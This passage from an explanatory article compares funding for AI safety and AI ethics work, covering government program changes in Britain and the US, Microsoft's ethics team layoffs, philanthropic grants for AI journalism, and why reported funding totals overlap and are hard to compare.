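There is better evidence for the distraction argument in government. In September 2023, while preparing its AI safety summit, Britain disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. But its research funding agency had announced £31 million for a program on responsible AI that June, so officials had not abandoned the subject. In February 2025 the body that had grown out of the taskforce became the AI Security Institute, and the government said it would not focus on bias. By then the government was emphasizing crime and national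 security more than either field's traditional concerns.

In the United States, politics has been a larger threat to AI ethics research than competition from AI safety research. Starting in April 2025, the NSF canceled more than a thousand grants, many of them for work on diversity or misinformation, because they no longer matched the Trump administration's priorities.

Companies can also cut ethics work to move faster. Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team in March 2023, about five weeks after it launched the new Bing. The team had shrunk from about 30 people to seven the previous fall, and the company was cutting 10,000 jobs. Microsoft kept a separate office for responsible AI, but the timing of the layoffs suggests that public failures do not reliably strengthen the teams meant to prevent harm. The team's funding did not obviously go to research on extinction.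 According to the newsletter Platformer, executives were pressing staff to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

### Paying for news coverage

Funding can also influence the news, which makes the order of events harder to establish. In October 2026, Tani reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was paying for coverage of AI. Humanity AI had already given $500,000 to the Pulitzer Center, which trains and supports journalists who cover AI.

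These journalists may be entirely independent, and a grant can pay for careful reporting that a newspaper could not afford. But if more stories about AI risk appear in 2027, new failures may not have caused the increase.

### Why the totals are hard to compare

Companies probably spend more on making AI safe and fair than many of these donors, but they disclose little about it. The work is also hard to separate from product development, since training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. Companies' promises don't reliably show what they spend. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team that would work on aligning superhuman AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share.

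Another problem is that funders don't divide neatly into "safety" and "ethics". Musk's gift paid for work on AI's economic effects and on systems that explain their decisions, both of which an ethics fund could have supported. The Packard Foundation helped found Humanity AI, but the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* also lists $450,000 in grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from different countries discuss how to reduce AI risks. When the Omidyar Network joined the 2023 pledge, its *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* quoted Michele Lawrence Jawando, one of its senior vice presidents, on moving away from "both current and extreme harms".

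The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is even harder to classify. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summary of donors from the summer of 2026, estimates that the foundation will spend $250 million that year on "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths may have influenced that last priority, though the bulletin does not give the foundation's reasons. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 local nonprofits exploring how AI could help with social services, the arts and journalism. Some of this might count as ethics funding, and some is closer to helping people adopt the technology.

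Even people who agree on the labels can reach different totals. The bulletin's figures for safety donors add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but according to the bulletin, some money is counted twice, once when a large donor gives it to a smaller fund and again when that fund passes it on. The 2026 estimate for one donor is double its figure for the first half of the year. The bulletin lists $400 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, while Coefficient Giving reports $351 million, perhaps because the two figures include different programs.

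Announcements of ethics funding can be just as misleading. In May 2026, Humanity AI announced $18 million, of which $8 million was in grants and $10 million was set aside for a later competition. It announced the same $10 million again when it opened the competition in September.
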